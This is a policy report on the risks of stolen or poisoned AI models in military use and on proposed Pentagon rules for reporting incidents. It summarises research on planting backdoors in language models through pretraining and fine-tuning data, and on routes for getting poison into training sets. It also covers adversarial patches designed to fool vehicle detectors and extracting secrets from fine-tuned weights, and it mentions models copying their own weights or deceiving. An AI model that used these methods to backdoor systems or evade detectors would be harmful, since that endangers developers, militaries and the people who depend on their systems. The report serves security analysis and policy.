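420,000 ÷ 12 billion = 0.0035 percent

420,000 ÷ 260 billion = 0.00016 percent

The attack worked about as well on the largest model, even though the poisoned share of its training data was about 22 times smaller. One likely reason is that clean documents almost never contain the trigger, so adding more of them does little to counteract the poisoned ones. Larger models also tend to need fewer examples to learn something. If the pattern continues at larger sizes, poisoning will get easier as models grow, because a bigger corpus offers more places to plant documents and the attacker doesn't need to plant any more of them.

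The team found the same pattern in other settings. They resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1 to 5 percent, and success still depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model was trained on. They also ran one backdoored Pythia model through eight standard tests of language and reasoning. None of its scores changed by more than one percentage point, and four rose slightly.

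Poisoning a model through fine-tuning took even fewer examples. The team used OpenAI's public fine-tuning service to teach GPT-3.5 Turbo the same switch to German. Between 50 and 90 poisoned examples were enough for a success rate above 80 percent, whether the whole set had 1,000 examples or 100,000. They also planted a more worrying behaviour in Llama 3.1, compliance with harmful requests, and again the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the set.

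The experiment's largest model was much smaller than today's frontier models, and gibberish is about the simplest behaviour an attacker could plant. The 72 models also never went through fine-tuning. When the team simulated that step on the German-switching Pythia models, the backdoor almost disappeared. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 corrective examples cut the backdoor's success rate to below 30 percent. But those examples were German questions with English answers, which directly targeted the planted behaviour, and a real developer wouldn't know what to correct.

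Anthropic argued in its account of the experiment that an attacker's main problem is getting any chosen text into the training set, not the number of documents. It reasoned that an attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could make that page longer. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adds that the result makes poisoning more plausible but doesn't prove that 250 documents could teach a frontier model something as complex as stealing data.

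### Backdoors that survive fine-tuning

A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a harmful behaviour and a complete training process. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens from FineWeb, a public collection of web text. They then used clean data to turn each model into an agent that carries out tasks by typing commands. The simulated attacker could add text only to the pre-training data. The planted behaviour was to download and run a script from the attacker's server, and the attacker could rewrite that script at any time.

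With 0.1 percent of the corpus poisoned, the largest agent produced the attacker's command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7 percent of the test prompts that contained the trigger. The figure was 51.9 percent for the middle-sized agent and 13.1 percent for the smallest. The poisoned agents never produced the command on a set of ordinary command-line tasks. The largest ones began their answers to these tasks correctly 67.2 percent of the time, against 64.6 percent for an unpoisoned agent, so a customer who tested the agents on such tasks would have had no reason to prefer the unpoisoned one.

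The trigger in that test was any file path containing a certain company's name. Someone at that company could set off the backdoor by asking the agent to work in such a folder. Under the NIST taxonomy, backdoor attacks require control over both the training data and the later inputs, but here the attacker needed only the training data. A more traditional trigger, a rare string that the attacker would have to plant where the agent would read it, worked on only 10.5 percent of prompts.

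A harmful backdoor that has to survive fine-tuning seems to need far more poisoned documents than one that produces gibberish, at least in small models. A poisoning rate of 0.1 percent meant about 500,000 documents. With only 2,500 documents containing the rare string, the attack worked on 1.4 percent of prompts in a single training run. These results therefore don't show that 250 documents are enough for a harmful backdoor. Success rose with model size, which is a bad sign, but 4 billion parameters is far below frontier scale, and how the number of documents needed changes in a frontier model is still unknown.

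The poisoned documents that worked best read like routine technical writing, so they would be hard to pick out by their style. Hu and colleagues also cite work by Wassim Bouaziz and others in which the trigger never appears in the training data. A company could miss that attack even if it knew the trigger phrase and searched its data for it.

### How an outsider can reach training data

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical* (Nicholas Carlini and others, 2023) describes two ways for an outsider to get chosen content into a training set. The first uses lapsed domain names. Publishers of large image datasets often distribute a list of web addresses instead of the images. If a listed site's domain lapses, anyone can buy it and put new content at the same address, and people who download the dataset afterwards will get the new content. Carlini's team calculated that $60 would have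 bought control of 0.01 percent of either of two popular datasets.

The second way is to edit Wikipedia just before a snapshot of the site is taken. AI developers often train on these snapshots, which are produced on a predictable schedule. Volunteers remove most vandalism quickly, but a bad edit captured in a snapshot stays there even if they fix the live page minutes later. Carlini's team estimated that an attacker could alter up to 6.5 percent of Wikipedia's tokens this way. According to Souly and colleagues, that would poison about 0.27 percent of Dolma, a large public training set. This is roughly 1,700 times the share that 250 documents made up in the 13-billion-parameter experiment.

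A recommended defence against the first attack is for dataset publishers to provide a cryptographic hash of each file, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes, so that downloaders can discard anything that doesn't match. A hash doesn't help if the page was already malicious when the publisher first recorded it. It can also cause downloaders to discard pages that their owners have updated for ordinary reasons.

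Since 2023, researchers have also begun to measure how much planted text survives the journey into a training set. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) divides the journey into steps. The attacker must be able to put text on a page, the crawler (the software that copies web pages) must capture that text, and the developer's filters must keep it:

P(text reaches training) = P(injectable) × P(captured) × P(not filtered)

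Each factor is conditional on the earlier steps succeeding. Site owners control the first factor, and crawler operators and developers control the others, so an attacker can influence the result only indirectly.

*Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) traced a real example involving Nepenthes, a program that traps AI crawlers in an endless maze of generated pages. Common Crawl, a non-profit whose web archive feeds many training sets, captured 53 pages from one maze in 2025, and one of them ended up in FineWeb. The researchers confirmed the match by the time of capture, which agreed to the second. When they reconstructed FineWeb's filters, 3 percent of the maze pages passed. The relevant crawl held 34 of the pages, so about one (34 × 0.03) would be expected to pass.

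At that rate, an attacker who wanted 250 documents in FineWeb would need a crawler to capture about 8,300 pages. A careful attacker would probably need far fewer. The same researchers found that poisoned documents from published attacks passed the filters about as often as comparable clean documents. Filters mostly select for text that looks well written, which false or malicious pages can be.

### Other attacks and honest mistakes

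Several other events can make a model misbehave, and people sometimes call them poisoning too.

| Event | What changes | Is the change in the weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Data the model learns from | Yes |
| Model poisoning | The weights or the training process | Yes |
| Evasion | An input to the finished model | No |
| Prompt injection | Instructions that reach the finished model | No |
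| Honest error in data | Data the model learns from, by accident | Yes |

Evasion means crafting an input that a finished model gets wrong, and it is common. In the second half of 2020, the face recognition service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its identity checks, some by people wearing masks or using deepfakes, according to Vassilev and colleagues. The attackers didn't change the model, so it needs no repair once the service blocks a trick.

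Prompt injection works because a language model receives instructions and data through the same channel. An attacker hides instructions in an email or a web page, and a model that reads either one may follow them. This can look just like a backdoor, especially one whose trigger the attacker has planted on a web page. One way to tell them apart is to give the same input to a clean model, since a prompt injection would often work on a clean model too. When Hu and colleagues did this, their clean models never produced the attacker's command.

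Model poisoning includes directly editing a checkpoint. A customer who downloads a third party's model may get one the supplier has tampered with. Users can't tell whether a backdoor came from data or from editing, but the company needs to know. If an intruder edited a checkpoint last week, the company can go back to an earlier copy, but if the poison was in the pre-training data, every copy saved since the model learned from it is suspect.

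Honest errors in data are harder to separate from poisoning, because the effect on the model can be identical. A mislabelled photograph does the same damage whether the person who labelled it was careless or hostile. A reporting rule for weight theft can ignore motive and depend on who controls the copy. If a rule for poisoning ignored motive, a company would have to report all the mistakes and nonsense that fill web text. A workable rule would require reasonable grounds to suspect intent, but not proof. The same odd phrase followed by the same instruction on hundreds of unrelated pages would meet that standard, but a wrong date in one article wouldn't.

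### Documents that a model looks up

Planting a false document in a collection that a finished model searches is not data poisoning by this definition, because the model doesn't learn from the document. NIST's taxonomy calls this attack "knowledge base poisoning" but lists it under indirect prompt injection. The attack can still be powerful. Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which a single crafted document made a system misbehave in several ways.

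The two cases need different repairs. Deleting a false document from the collection stops the model from retrieving it again, but a model already trained on a false document doesn't change when someone deletes that document from the training set. It still makes sense that Gillibrand's June bill treats the two together, because an analyst gets a wrong answer either way. A false document in the collection also becomes training data if a company later trains a model on conversations that quoted it.

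### Propaganda and artists' tools

Propaganda is targeted poisoning if it is written for web crawlers so that AI models will repeat its claims, even if every article is legal and none contains a trigger. Crawlers also copy the propaganda that governments have long published for people to read, but this isn't poisoning if its effect on models is only a by-product.

The Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites with few human readers, is a suspected example. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported that leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims about a third of the time. Several chatbots cited its articles directly, which suggests they found them through live search. That part of the problem would then come from false documents retrieved in the search, and it is hard to say how much the training data contributed.

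Artists can also use software that subtly alters their images so that a model trained on them learns the wrong thing. This fits the definition because the artist alters the data in order to change the model. Many people would call it self-defence, since the artist owns the picture and the developer may have copied it without permission. A reporting rule could cover it without implying that the artist did anything wrong. A military customer would presumably care more about a hidden command in a model than about the model imitating a drawing style badly.

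### Contaminated synthetic data

Synthetic data is text or images that one model generates to train another. If the first model is unreliable, its mistakes are accidental. But if it has a backdoor, or if an intruder has changed its instructions, training on its output may teach the second model the behaviour the attacker intended. This can happen even when the staff who generated the data acted in good faith and the attacker had never heard of the second model.

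This should count as poisoning because the behaviour got into the data through someone's deliberate interference, even though there was an extra step between the attacker and the victim. The company may find it very hard to prove, though, particularly if another firm supplied the first model.

### Poison that filters remove

A poisoned page that the filters remove before training is an attempt at data poisoning. The model is never trained on it, and the company can delete it easily. If every such page were a reportable incident, developers would have to report much of the junk on the internet.

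The clearest threshold is the moment the training program uses the planted data to adjust the weights. It makes sense to treat the poisoning as complete from then on, even if nobody has seen the model misbehave. In the gibberish experiment, 100 planted documents were too few to produce the behaviour and 250 were enough, but nobody knows the numbers for other behaviours or for a frontier model. A company that finds 100 planted documents in its training set also can't be sure it has found them all.

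Some failed poisoning attempts would still be worth knowing about. If a filter catches 300 pages with the same hidden instruction, somebody has probably tried to poison that company's models, and pages with different wording may have passed the filter.

### Real cases

Most evidence on poisoning comes from experiments in which researchers attacked models, but Vassilev and colleagues list three documented attacks on working systems. In 2016 Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on Twitter, and within 24 hours users had taught it to behave so badly that the company took it down. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to Gmail to confuse its spam filter so that their other malicious emails would get through. In the third case, somebody submitted many slightly different samples of one ransomware family through a virus-sharing platform, which led VirusTotal, a service that identifies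 malicious files, to misclassify it.

The other two examples fit the definition well, but Tay is weaker because users could get it to repeat offensive sentences on request, which involves no learning. All three systems kept updating on whatever the public sent them, so attackers could see the effect quickly and adjust. An outsider who plants text in the pre-training data of a large language model gets no such feedback, and has to wait months for a model that may or may not have learned from it.

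The Nepenthes page shows that text from an anti-crawler tool can reach a public training set, but there is no evidence that the page changed any model. It was only one page of nonsense, and even 100 documents failed in the gibberish experiment. Known cases are a poor guide to how often backdoors occur, because most users would never notice one.

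## How a stolen or poisoned model could harm military operations

There is no public case of a stolen or poisoned model causing a military operation to fail. The argument that one could do so relies on chains of events, and the evidence for some links is much better than for others. Once an enemy has stolen or poisoned a model, the chance of harm is roughly

P(harm) = P(the attack works) × P(nobody catches the error in time)

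Suppose a stolen model lets an enemy hide tanks from a drone's software half the time, and analysts or other sensors find four out of five of the tanks the software misses. One tank in ten then escapes notice.

In the table below, "observed" means the harm has happened outside a laboratory, "experiment" means researchers have produced it on purpose, and "inferred" means it follows from other facts but nobody has publicly shown it.

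| Possible harm | What else it takes | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Theft: the enemy uses the model | The model beats those the enemy already has | Observed with leaked models, inferred for a stolen frontier model |
| Theft: the enemy removes its safeguards | Some chips and a small set of examples | Experiment |
| Theft: the enemy finds inputs that fool it | The military still runs that version, and the trick works outdoors | Experiment, mostly on civilian cars and public radar images |
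| Theft: the enemy extracts secrets | Someone trained the model on secret data | Experiment on commercial models, inferred for military ones |
| Poisoning: software mislabels a vehicle | The backdoor survives training, and the camera sees the trigger | Experiment with military vehicles, weak effect |
| Poisoning: summaries become slanted | Analysts don't read the originals | Experiment on general models, inferred for intelligence work |
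| Poisoning: targeting or supply advice is wrong | Staff act on it without an independent check | Inferred |
| Poisoning: a coding agent runs an attacker's commands | The agent has the permissions and a network connection | Experiment on small models |

### Using the stolen model

The simplest harm is that an adversary uses the stolen model, for example to translate intercepted messages or write software for cyberattacks. Armed forces already do this with models they can get legally. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers at institutions tied to China's army had built a military question-answering tool on an early version of Meta's Llama.

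The main reason to expect less harm from theft is that an adversary who can download a strong open model gains only the difference between that model and the stolen one. If Chinese developers are six to 12 months behind, as Representative Harrigan estimated, a thief saves about that much time and has to steal again to keep that advantage.

A few months could still matter if the new model can do something dangerous that older ones can't. Stassis (2026) reports in *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation* that Under Secretary Emil Michael said in June he was worried about the "cyber weapons" that companies were releasing, such as Anthropic's Mythos. A thief could remove such a model's refusals by fine-tuning it. In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning weakens a model's safety training even when the user doesn't intend it to (cited in *Understanding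 Adversarial Transfer*, 2025). Anyone can also fine-tune away an open model's refusals, so the loss of safeguards matters only for abilities that open models lack.

### Finding inputs that fool the model

A thief can also use the weights against the military that relies on the model. Most experiments on this involve detectors, programs that find objects in an image and draw boxes around them. The attacker designs a patch, a printed pattern that goes on a vehicle's roof, and improves it much as a company trains a model, except that the weights stay fixed and the patch changes:

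new patch = old patch − (step size × gradient of the detector's confidence)

Confidence is the detector's score, from 0 to 1, for whether a vehicle is there. The attacker averages the gradient over many photographs, viewing angles and lighting conditions so that the patch works in more than one picture.

Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, used a roof patch of 200 by 160 pixels, or 96,000 numbers at three colour values per pixel. An attacker with the model's weights can calculate how a small change to each number would affect the output, all in one pass through the model. An attacker who can only send queries, changing one number at a time, would need about 96,000 queries to get the same information. More efficient query methods need fewer, but a military drone won't answer an enemy's queries at all.

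An attacker who doesn't steal the weights can realistically design the patch on a substitute model and hope that it also fools the real one. Theft therefore adds only the extra harm that an attack can do with the real weights compared with the best available substitute.

Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026) measured this difference in *ARMOR*. They fine-tuned a car detector on 780 overhead photographs of a side street and tested it on 63 more. They made one patch using the detector's own weights and another using the model before fine-tuning. They repeated the test on drone images of a crowded car park, and again with detectors they had hardened against patches. A detector normally reports a car only if its confidence is at least 0.50.

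| Average confidence | No patch | Patch from a substitute | Patch from the detector's own weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side street | 0.96 | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| Drone over car park | 0.94 | 0.55 | 0.43 |
| Side street, hardened detector | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Drone over car park, hardened detector | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.71 |

On the side street, the substitute was enough to hide the average car without the weights. In the car park, having the weights lowered average confidence from just above the threshold to just below it, though individual cars varied widely. The substitute had an advantage in both tests because it was the detector's direct ancestor and the simulated attacker had the defender's training photographs. A patch designed on YOLOv3, an older detector, lowered the average confidence of the much smaller YOLOv11n only from 0.66 to 0.55.

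Other experiments give different results for how much the real weights add. Zhu, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy in Semantics, Antagonistic in Space*, attacked three detectors that combine visible and infrared drone images. Using each detector's own weights, they hid 88.9, 91.3 and 64.2 percent of vehicles. With the better of two substitute models, they hid 82.8, 90.6 and 64.0 percent, so the real weights added only 6.1 percentage points for the first detector and less than one point for each of the others. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) reports that camouflage designed on substitute models cut the detection scores of models not used to design it by at least 47.1 percent.

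*Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (2026) reports the opposite result for self-driving cars. The attack was meant to shift a vehicle's apparent position, but the best final shift was 0.13 metres on detectors other than the one it was designed for. Shifting a detection box by a chosen amount seems to depend more on the detector's inner workings than making the box disappear does.

An attacker can also mislead a large commercial model by working only on a substitute. Fu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *GeoThreat*, altered overhead photographs so that a model would describe a different scene, such as a car park instead of a residential area. They designed the changes using five image encoders, which turn pictures into numbers, without access to the target models' weights. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini gave roughly the description they wanted for 50.0 percent of images in one test and 70.6 percent in another.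 The changes were too faint for a person to notice, but an attacker has to make them in the image file, which on an isolated military network would require a separate break-in.

Stolen weights are most useful to an attacker when no public model resembles the one in service. If a contractor fine-tunes a public detector for the army, an enemy can download a close substitute for free, so keeping the army's version secret gives less protection.

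### From the computer to the battlefield

A patch that works on a computer may fail on a real vehicle because printers can't reproduce every colour, the flat part of a roof is small, and a camera high above the ground blurs fine detail.

Woo and Lee had the weights of the detector they attacked. In edited images, their patch on a car's roof cut the detector's accuracy score from 56.22 to 5.98 out of 100. Printed patches of about 1.2 by 0.8 metres also worked, but their effect varied. When filmed from about 40 metres up, they reduced the detector's average confidence to between 20 and 34 percent of its normal level. When filmed from a drone at about 60 metres, they reduced it to between 21 and 75 percent, and the patch worked far better in shade than in sun. Strips laid on the ground around the car reduced confidence more than the roof patch in edited images, but less outdoors.

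Some of the effect comes just from covering the roof. In the edited images, a patch of random colours cut the accuracy score to 20.01. An enemy could get that part of the effect with a tarpaulin, without stealing the model.

In *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) designed decals within the limits of printing, roof size and camera blur, and compared each with a control decal of the same size. In simulation, their decals fooled detectors at most 2.6 percentage points more often than the controls did. Models that label every pixel were more vulnerable, by up to 12 points. The team found no effect when they photographed printed decals, but this test was too small to rule out the simulated rate of 12.1 percent, because its upper bound was 13.3 percent.

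Other sensors make the attack harder, since a pattern that confuses an ordinary camera may do nothing to an infrared one. In one test by Zhu and colleagues, a patch without an infrared component hid 32.3 percent of vehicles from a detector that used both kinds of image. Adding a matching infrared pattern raised this to 53.1 percent. Their full method reached 64.2 percent, but it relied on using image-editing software to move the vehicle sideways in the infrared image, an effect that paint could not produce on a real tank.

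Radar-recognition models are harder still to attack in practice. In *SRAW-Attack*, Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2026) used the weights of eight such models to distort radar images of ten types of vehicle, and fooled the models 78.62 percent of the time on average. They altered images the radar had already produced, and acknowledged that creating the same distortion in the real world remains difficult.

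### Rehearsing on a copy

An enemy can place real objects around a vehicle instead of distorting its image. *SAIPAS* (2025) describes a simulation of this using corner reflectors, which are metal corners that bounce radar back strongly. The vehicles came from a public set of military radar images that includes the T-62 tank. Four reflectors, each about 30 centimetres across, made a recognition model with 99.6 percent accuracy misidentify the vehicles 69.1 percent of the time. Four reflectors in random positions caused errors only 7.4 percent of the time, so most of the effect came from knowing where to put them.

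The search for good positions tried 2,400 layouts (40 in each of 60 rounds) and checked each against radar images from many directions. It used only the model's outputs, so an attacker with a copy of the model could run the search in private. An attacker without a copy would have to use a substitute model. Layouts designed on the best substitute fooled another model 76.9 percent of the time, but layouts designed on most other models were much less effective against a different target.

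An enemy could presumably practice deceiving a language model in the same way, by writing false reports and checking which ones a stolen copy repeats in its summaries. This is an inference, but the method requires only ordinary use of the copy.

AI models are soon outdated, but this limits the harm described here less than it limits ordinary use of a stolen model. A thief who wants the best available model loses interest when a better one comes out, while one who wants to fool a particular army needs the version that army runs, however old it is. An adversarial patch may still work after the model is updated, because in experiments by Wang and colleagues, weaknesses in the original model carried over to the fine-tuned one. Isolating the network doesn't help much either, since the patch enters through the camera and the thief may have taken the weights from the supplier.

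### Secrets in the weights

If a contractor fine-tunes a model on classified reports, a thief may be able to recover parts of them. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* cites work by Milad Nasr and colleagues that extracted training data from commercial language models. They did it from outside, and someone with the weights has more options. For example, a thief who suspects that a particular sentence was in the secret data can compare how well two models predict it:

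score = error of the public base model − error of the stolen fine-tuned model

A high score means that fine-tuning made the sentence much easier to predict, which suggests the model learned from it or from something similar. The method gives false alarms, and it only tests guesses the thief already has.

A thief who copies a general-purpose model from its developer gets none of the army's secrets unless the developer trained the model on them. When an officer types a secret into a chatbot, the weights don't change, although the text may leak from the provider's logs. If the army fine-tunes the model on secret data inside a classified network and keeps the result there, the thief has to break into that network to steal it.

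### A backdoor in image recognition

The closest experiment to a military case comes from TNO, a Dutch research organisation. For *AutoDetect*, Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues (2025) collected 1,456 images of civilian cars, military trucks and tanks. They pasted a small coloured patch into some of the training images and changed the labels in those images to "military truck". They then fine-tuned two detectors on this dataset and counted how often a patch in a new image made the detector detect a truck that wasn't there.

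The attack worked poorly. With 20 percent of the training images poisoned, it succeeded at most 10 percent of the time. With 40 percent poisoned, it succeeded at most 52.2 percent of the time, but the detector's score on clean images fell from 94.2 to 71.5, which any acceptance test would probably reveal. The detectors also mislabelled clean images about as often as patched ones, so they had probably learned from the wrong labels in general, not to respond to the patch.

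By contrast, 250 documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor in a language model. The image set was tiny, and the same attack has worked better on larger ones. At a poisoning rate of 30 percent, Liezenga and colleagues achieved a success rate of at most 28.9 percent with one detector, while the attack's inventors had reported 48.5 and 75.7 percent with the same detector on two standard sets. Nobody has published a test on a large military collection, so it's hard to say which result is the better guide.

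The attacker must also get the trigger in front of the camera. Liezenga and colleagues assumed that an enemy couldn't tamper with images inside a well-protected military system and would have to fix a real patch to a tank or building. According to *BadDet+* (2026), triggers made on a computer often work badly on real objects, though researchers have successfully used a T-shirt and a basketball. *FIGhost* (2025) adds that a physical trigger is hard to activate at a chosen moment and that somebody has to remove it afterwards.

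An object that happens to resemble the trigger can also set off the backdoor, a problem that *Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks with Data Distillation* (2024) examines. If the model kept identifying farm vehicles with a similar marking as tanks, somebody might investigate. The attacker wants a trigger that is common enough to place easily but rare enough that nobody else places it by accident.

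### Summaries, targeting, supplies and code

*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes attacks in which poisoned fine-tuning data changes a model's answers whenever a chosen topic comes up. If a model with this kind of backdoor summarised intelligence reports, it might describe most countries accurately but play down troop movements in one. The attacker wouldn't need to plant a trigger phrase in the reports, because analysts would bring up the topic themselves. An analyst who read the original reports would notice, but people use summaries to avoid reading the originals.

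Targeting support usually combines several tools, such as image recognition, a database of reports and software that ranks possible targets. A poisoned tool could add a false target to the list or leave out a real one. Human review is much better at catching false targets than omissions, because reviewers check each target on the list before an attack but don't see the ones left out. Review also works less well if the reviewer relies on a model's own summary to check its recommendation.

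In logistics, a poisoned model might underestimate how many spare parts a unit needs when its orders mention a certain vehicle or region. The shortage would build up slowly, and staff could check the forecasts against stock counts. The attacker would also need the shortage to appear at the right moment, which is hard to arrange months in advance. No published experiment tests either targeting or supply software of this kind, so the evidence for both harms comes from other tasks.

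The evidence for code is stronger. In the experiments by Hu and colleagues, poisoned pre-training data led an agent to download and run an attacker's script. The download would fail on an isolated military network because the agent couldn't reach the attacker's server. But isolation wouldn't stop a backdoored model from writing a security flaw into a program or deleting files it has permission to delete.

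Poisoning could also cause intrusion detection software to miss attacks. *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths* (2026) raises this risk for military security centres, which have little labelled data and may have to train on public datasets. If attack traffic containing a trigger is labelled "harmless" in the training data, the detector may let similar traffic through.

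### One base model in many systems

Most organisations fine-tune an existing base model for each task rather than train a large model from scratch, so a backdoor in the base model can end up in every system built on it. Demand for these systems is growing quickly. According to Stassis, Michael said in June that monthly AI users had risen from about 80,000 to 1.5 million in six months.

Sharing a base model makes simultaneous failure much more likely. If ten systems each independently have a 1 percent chance of containing a backdoor, the chance that all ten have one is 0.01 to the tenth power, or effectively zero. If all ten come from the same base model and the backdoor survives in each, the chance is 1 percent. Staff may also take agreement between two systems as confirmation when both have inherited the same fault.

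Fine-tuning sometimes removes a backdoor, but a customer can't rely on it. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that later fine-tuning can erase a backdoor, weaken it, leave it intact or redirect it. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), the length of the input triggered a backdoor that made the model reveal its system prompt. After the model was fine-tuned on an unrelated task, sorting news articles, the backdoor still worked about 40 percent of the time. The backdoored model scored 91.55 percent on the new task and a clean model scored 91.68 percent, so a customer would have seen no meaningful difference.

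Whether a backdoor survives fine-tuning depends partly on where in the model the attacker puts it. *Inject Once Survive Later* (2026) reports tests on a model that controls robot arms. After fine-tuning, backdoors worked only 10.8 percent of the time if they were in the parts of the model that fine-tuning changes most, while those in more stable parts were much more likely to survive. An attacker needs control over the weights to choose the location, which someone who only plants poisoned web pages doesn't have.

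To activate a surviving backdoor, an attacker also needs a trigger that can reach each system. A secret phrase would not affect software that processes only drone video, nor would a mark on a roof change a supply forecast. A compromised base model could therefore put many systems at risk without letting the attacker disrupt all of them at once.

### A drone that labels vehicles

Suppose an army flies drones whose software labels each vehicle as a car, a truck or a tank. A contractor made the software by fine-tuning a public detector on the army's photographs. An enemy wants to move 20 tanks past the drones.

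In the first version of the story, the enemy steals the fine-tuned weights. Its engineers design a roof patch, photograph their own tanks from the drones' usual height, and keep adjusting the patch until the stolen copy stops detecting most of them. If the final patch hides 15 of the 20 tanks, the commander sees five on the map. Those five are real, so checking them would only make the commander trust the map more.

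An analyst watching the video could still see all 20, each with a strange pattern on its roof. But the army has more video than its analysts can watch, so it uses the software, and the analysts mostly look at what the software reports. An infrared camera might also show the warm engines, and flying at a different height could help. In the simulations by Shrestha and colleagues, one pixel covered 5.6 centimetres of ground, so a two-metre decal was about 36 pixels wide. From twice the height, the same camera would show the decal only 18 pixels wide, and much of the pattern would blur.

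After discovering the theft, the army should have its own testers attack the model using the weights, to learn how it performs against someone who has them. It doesn't need to repeat its ordinary accuracy tests, because the model hasn't changed. The contractor can then harden the detector. Wang and colleagues did this by blacking out the backgrounds of training images and putting random patches on the cars, which raised average confidence against a patch made using the detector's own weights from 0.14 to 0.62. A stronger attack lowered it to 0.48, so hardening helps a lot but isn't a complete fix. A replacement built from the same public detector would need the same tests, since it could have the same weakness. Analysts should recheck video recorded since the theft, but reports from before it are as reliable as they ever were.

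In the second version, the enemy poisons the training data rather than stealing anything. It adds photographs of tanks with a small chequered square on the roof, labelled "truck", to a public collection that the contractor uses for training. Months later, the enemy paints the same square on its 20 tanks. If the backdoor works perfectly, the commander sees a supply convoy of 20 trucks. With the much lower success rates that Liezenga and colleagues measured, about ten tanks would pass as trucks if 40 percent of the training images were poisoned, and at most two if 20 percent were. The commander would then see a mixed column of tanks and trucks, which is common.

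Poisoning leaves the army with much more to re-test, because the model itself is faulty and good accuracy scores can't show that it is safe. The contractor has to search the training images, and would have to treat every version trained on them as suspect, as well as any other system that used them. Liezenga and colleagues built a scanner for this. Given one poisoned and one clean image from their military set, it rated the poisoned one as more suspicious about 94 percent of the time. However, it looks for visible patches and could miss a subtler trigger.

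Further fine-tuning on clean photographs might not remove the backdoor, so the safest repair is to retrain from a base model and a set of images whose history the army knows. Analysts would also have to recheck the labels the software has produced since it entered service, because the enemy could have used the square at any time.

An officer who learns afterwards that 20 tanks got through can't tell from the map alone which attack the enemy used, or whether the software made a mistake. Painted squares on captured tanks would be a clue, but a patch and a trigger can look alike. Until the army finds out the cause, it has to run both sets of tests.

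## What the Pentagon proposals would make contractors report

A military can choose the right tests for a stolen or poisoned model only if someone tells it what happened. Members of Congress wrote five related proposals in 2026. A House subcommittee drafted a reporting programme in May. Senator Gillibrand introduced S. 4656, the Secure and Accountable Military AI Act, on June 2, and on June 15 the Senate Armed Services Committee added a different reporting duty to its annual defence bill. A few days later, Representative Ronny Jackson of Texas proposed voluntary security guidance. In October, Banks and Gillibrand proposed a stand-alone bill that closely follows the Senate committee's text. None had become law by December 8, the date of the final version of the defence bill.

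### S. 4656, clause by clause

Most of S. 4656 concerns how the military may use AI. It would, for example, ban the Defense Department from using AI to select targets for nuclear weapons. Section 5 contains the reporting duty. It would require the Secretary of Defense to put a reporting clause in every new contract for an AI model or system starting 30 days after enactment, and to add one to existing contracts within 90 days. The department's guidance on the duty would also be due within 90 days, so a company that signed on day 30 could be bound by the duty for two months before the guidance came out.

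The clause would bind only suppliers of frontier models, and the bill sets no deadline for the Secretary to designate any. On the natural reading, nobody would have to report anything until the Secretary did so.

The bill lists seven kinds of covered incident.

| Clause | What the company would report | Limits in the wording | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Theft of weights or unauthorised access to them, a model's attempts to copy its own weights, and evidence of attempts or weaknesses | Evidence must be credible, weaknesses material | 72 hours |
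| B | Attempts to get at sensitive information, systems or intellectual property | A foreign adversary must be behind them | 72 hours |
| C | A compromise of the software, hardware, cloud or data supply chain | It could reasonably affect a model provided to the department | 72 hours |
| D | Poisoning, corruption, manipulation or unauthorised alteration of data, checkpoints, prompts, filters, tests or updates | None | 72 hours |
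| E | A weakness, backdoor or access failure that could allow tampering, extraction or misuse | Material | 7 days |
| F | Worrying behaviour by a model, such as deception or a large gain in hacking ability | Material, and new to the department | 7 days |
| G | Anything else that the Secretary decides needs timely notice | The Secretary's decision | None stated |

Clause A covers more than theft. It includes unauthorised access to weights even if nobody copied them, so it still applies when a company can't tell from its logs whether an intruder made a copy. Clause D covers edited checkpoints, false documents in a collection that a model searches, and rigged evaluations, as well as data poisoning. It doesn't cover a patch painted on a tank to fool a model, because the patch doesn't change anything on the list.

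Clause F, which has little to do with security breaches, would require a company to report within a week that it had trained a model much better at hacking than its last one, even if there had been no attack.

The seven-day deadline runs from when the company discovers "a behavior" that the guidance names or that a reasonable person would think likely to be material. That wording suits clause F but is awkward for clause E, since a badly protected storage folder isn't a behaviour. Clause G has no deadline, though the guidance must cover timelines and could set one.

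### What a report would contain and who would read it

The company would describe the incident and say when it happened, when the company found it, which model or training environment it affected, and how the attacker got in or probably got in. It would have to state whether anyone had accessed, altered, poisoned or copied the weights, training data, system prompts, source code, evaluation data or safety systems. It would also say what it had done in response and whether it had told any other federal agency.

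The hardest item for contractors to complete is probably the one asking them to assess the effect on the department's missions, because a company may have little idea what the military does with its model, particularly on a classified network. Many companies would leave this item nearly blank in their first reports, which the bill allows.

The company would send its report to the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering. The Secretary would then pass it to:

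- the contracting officer
- the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office
- the department's Chief Information Officer
- the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment
- the NSA's Artificial Intelligence Security Center
- the commander of US Cyber Command

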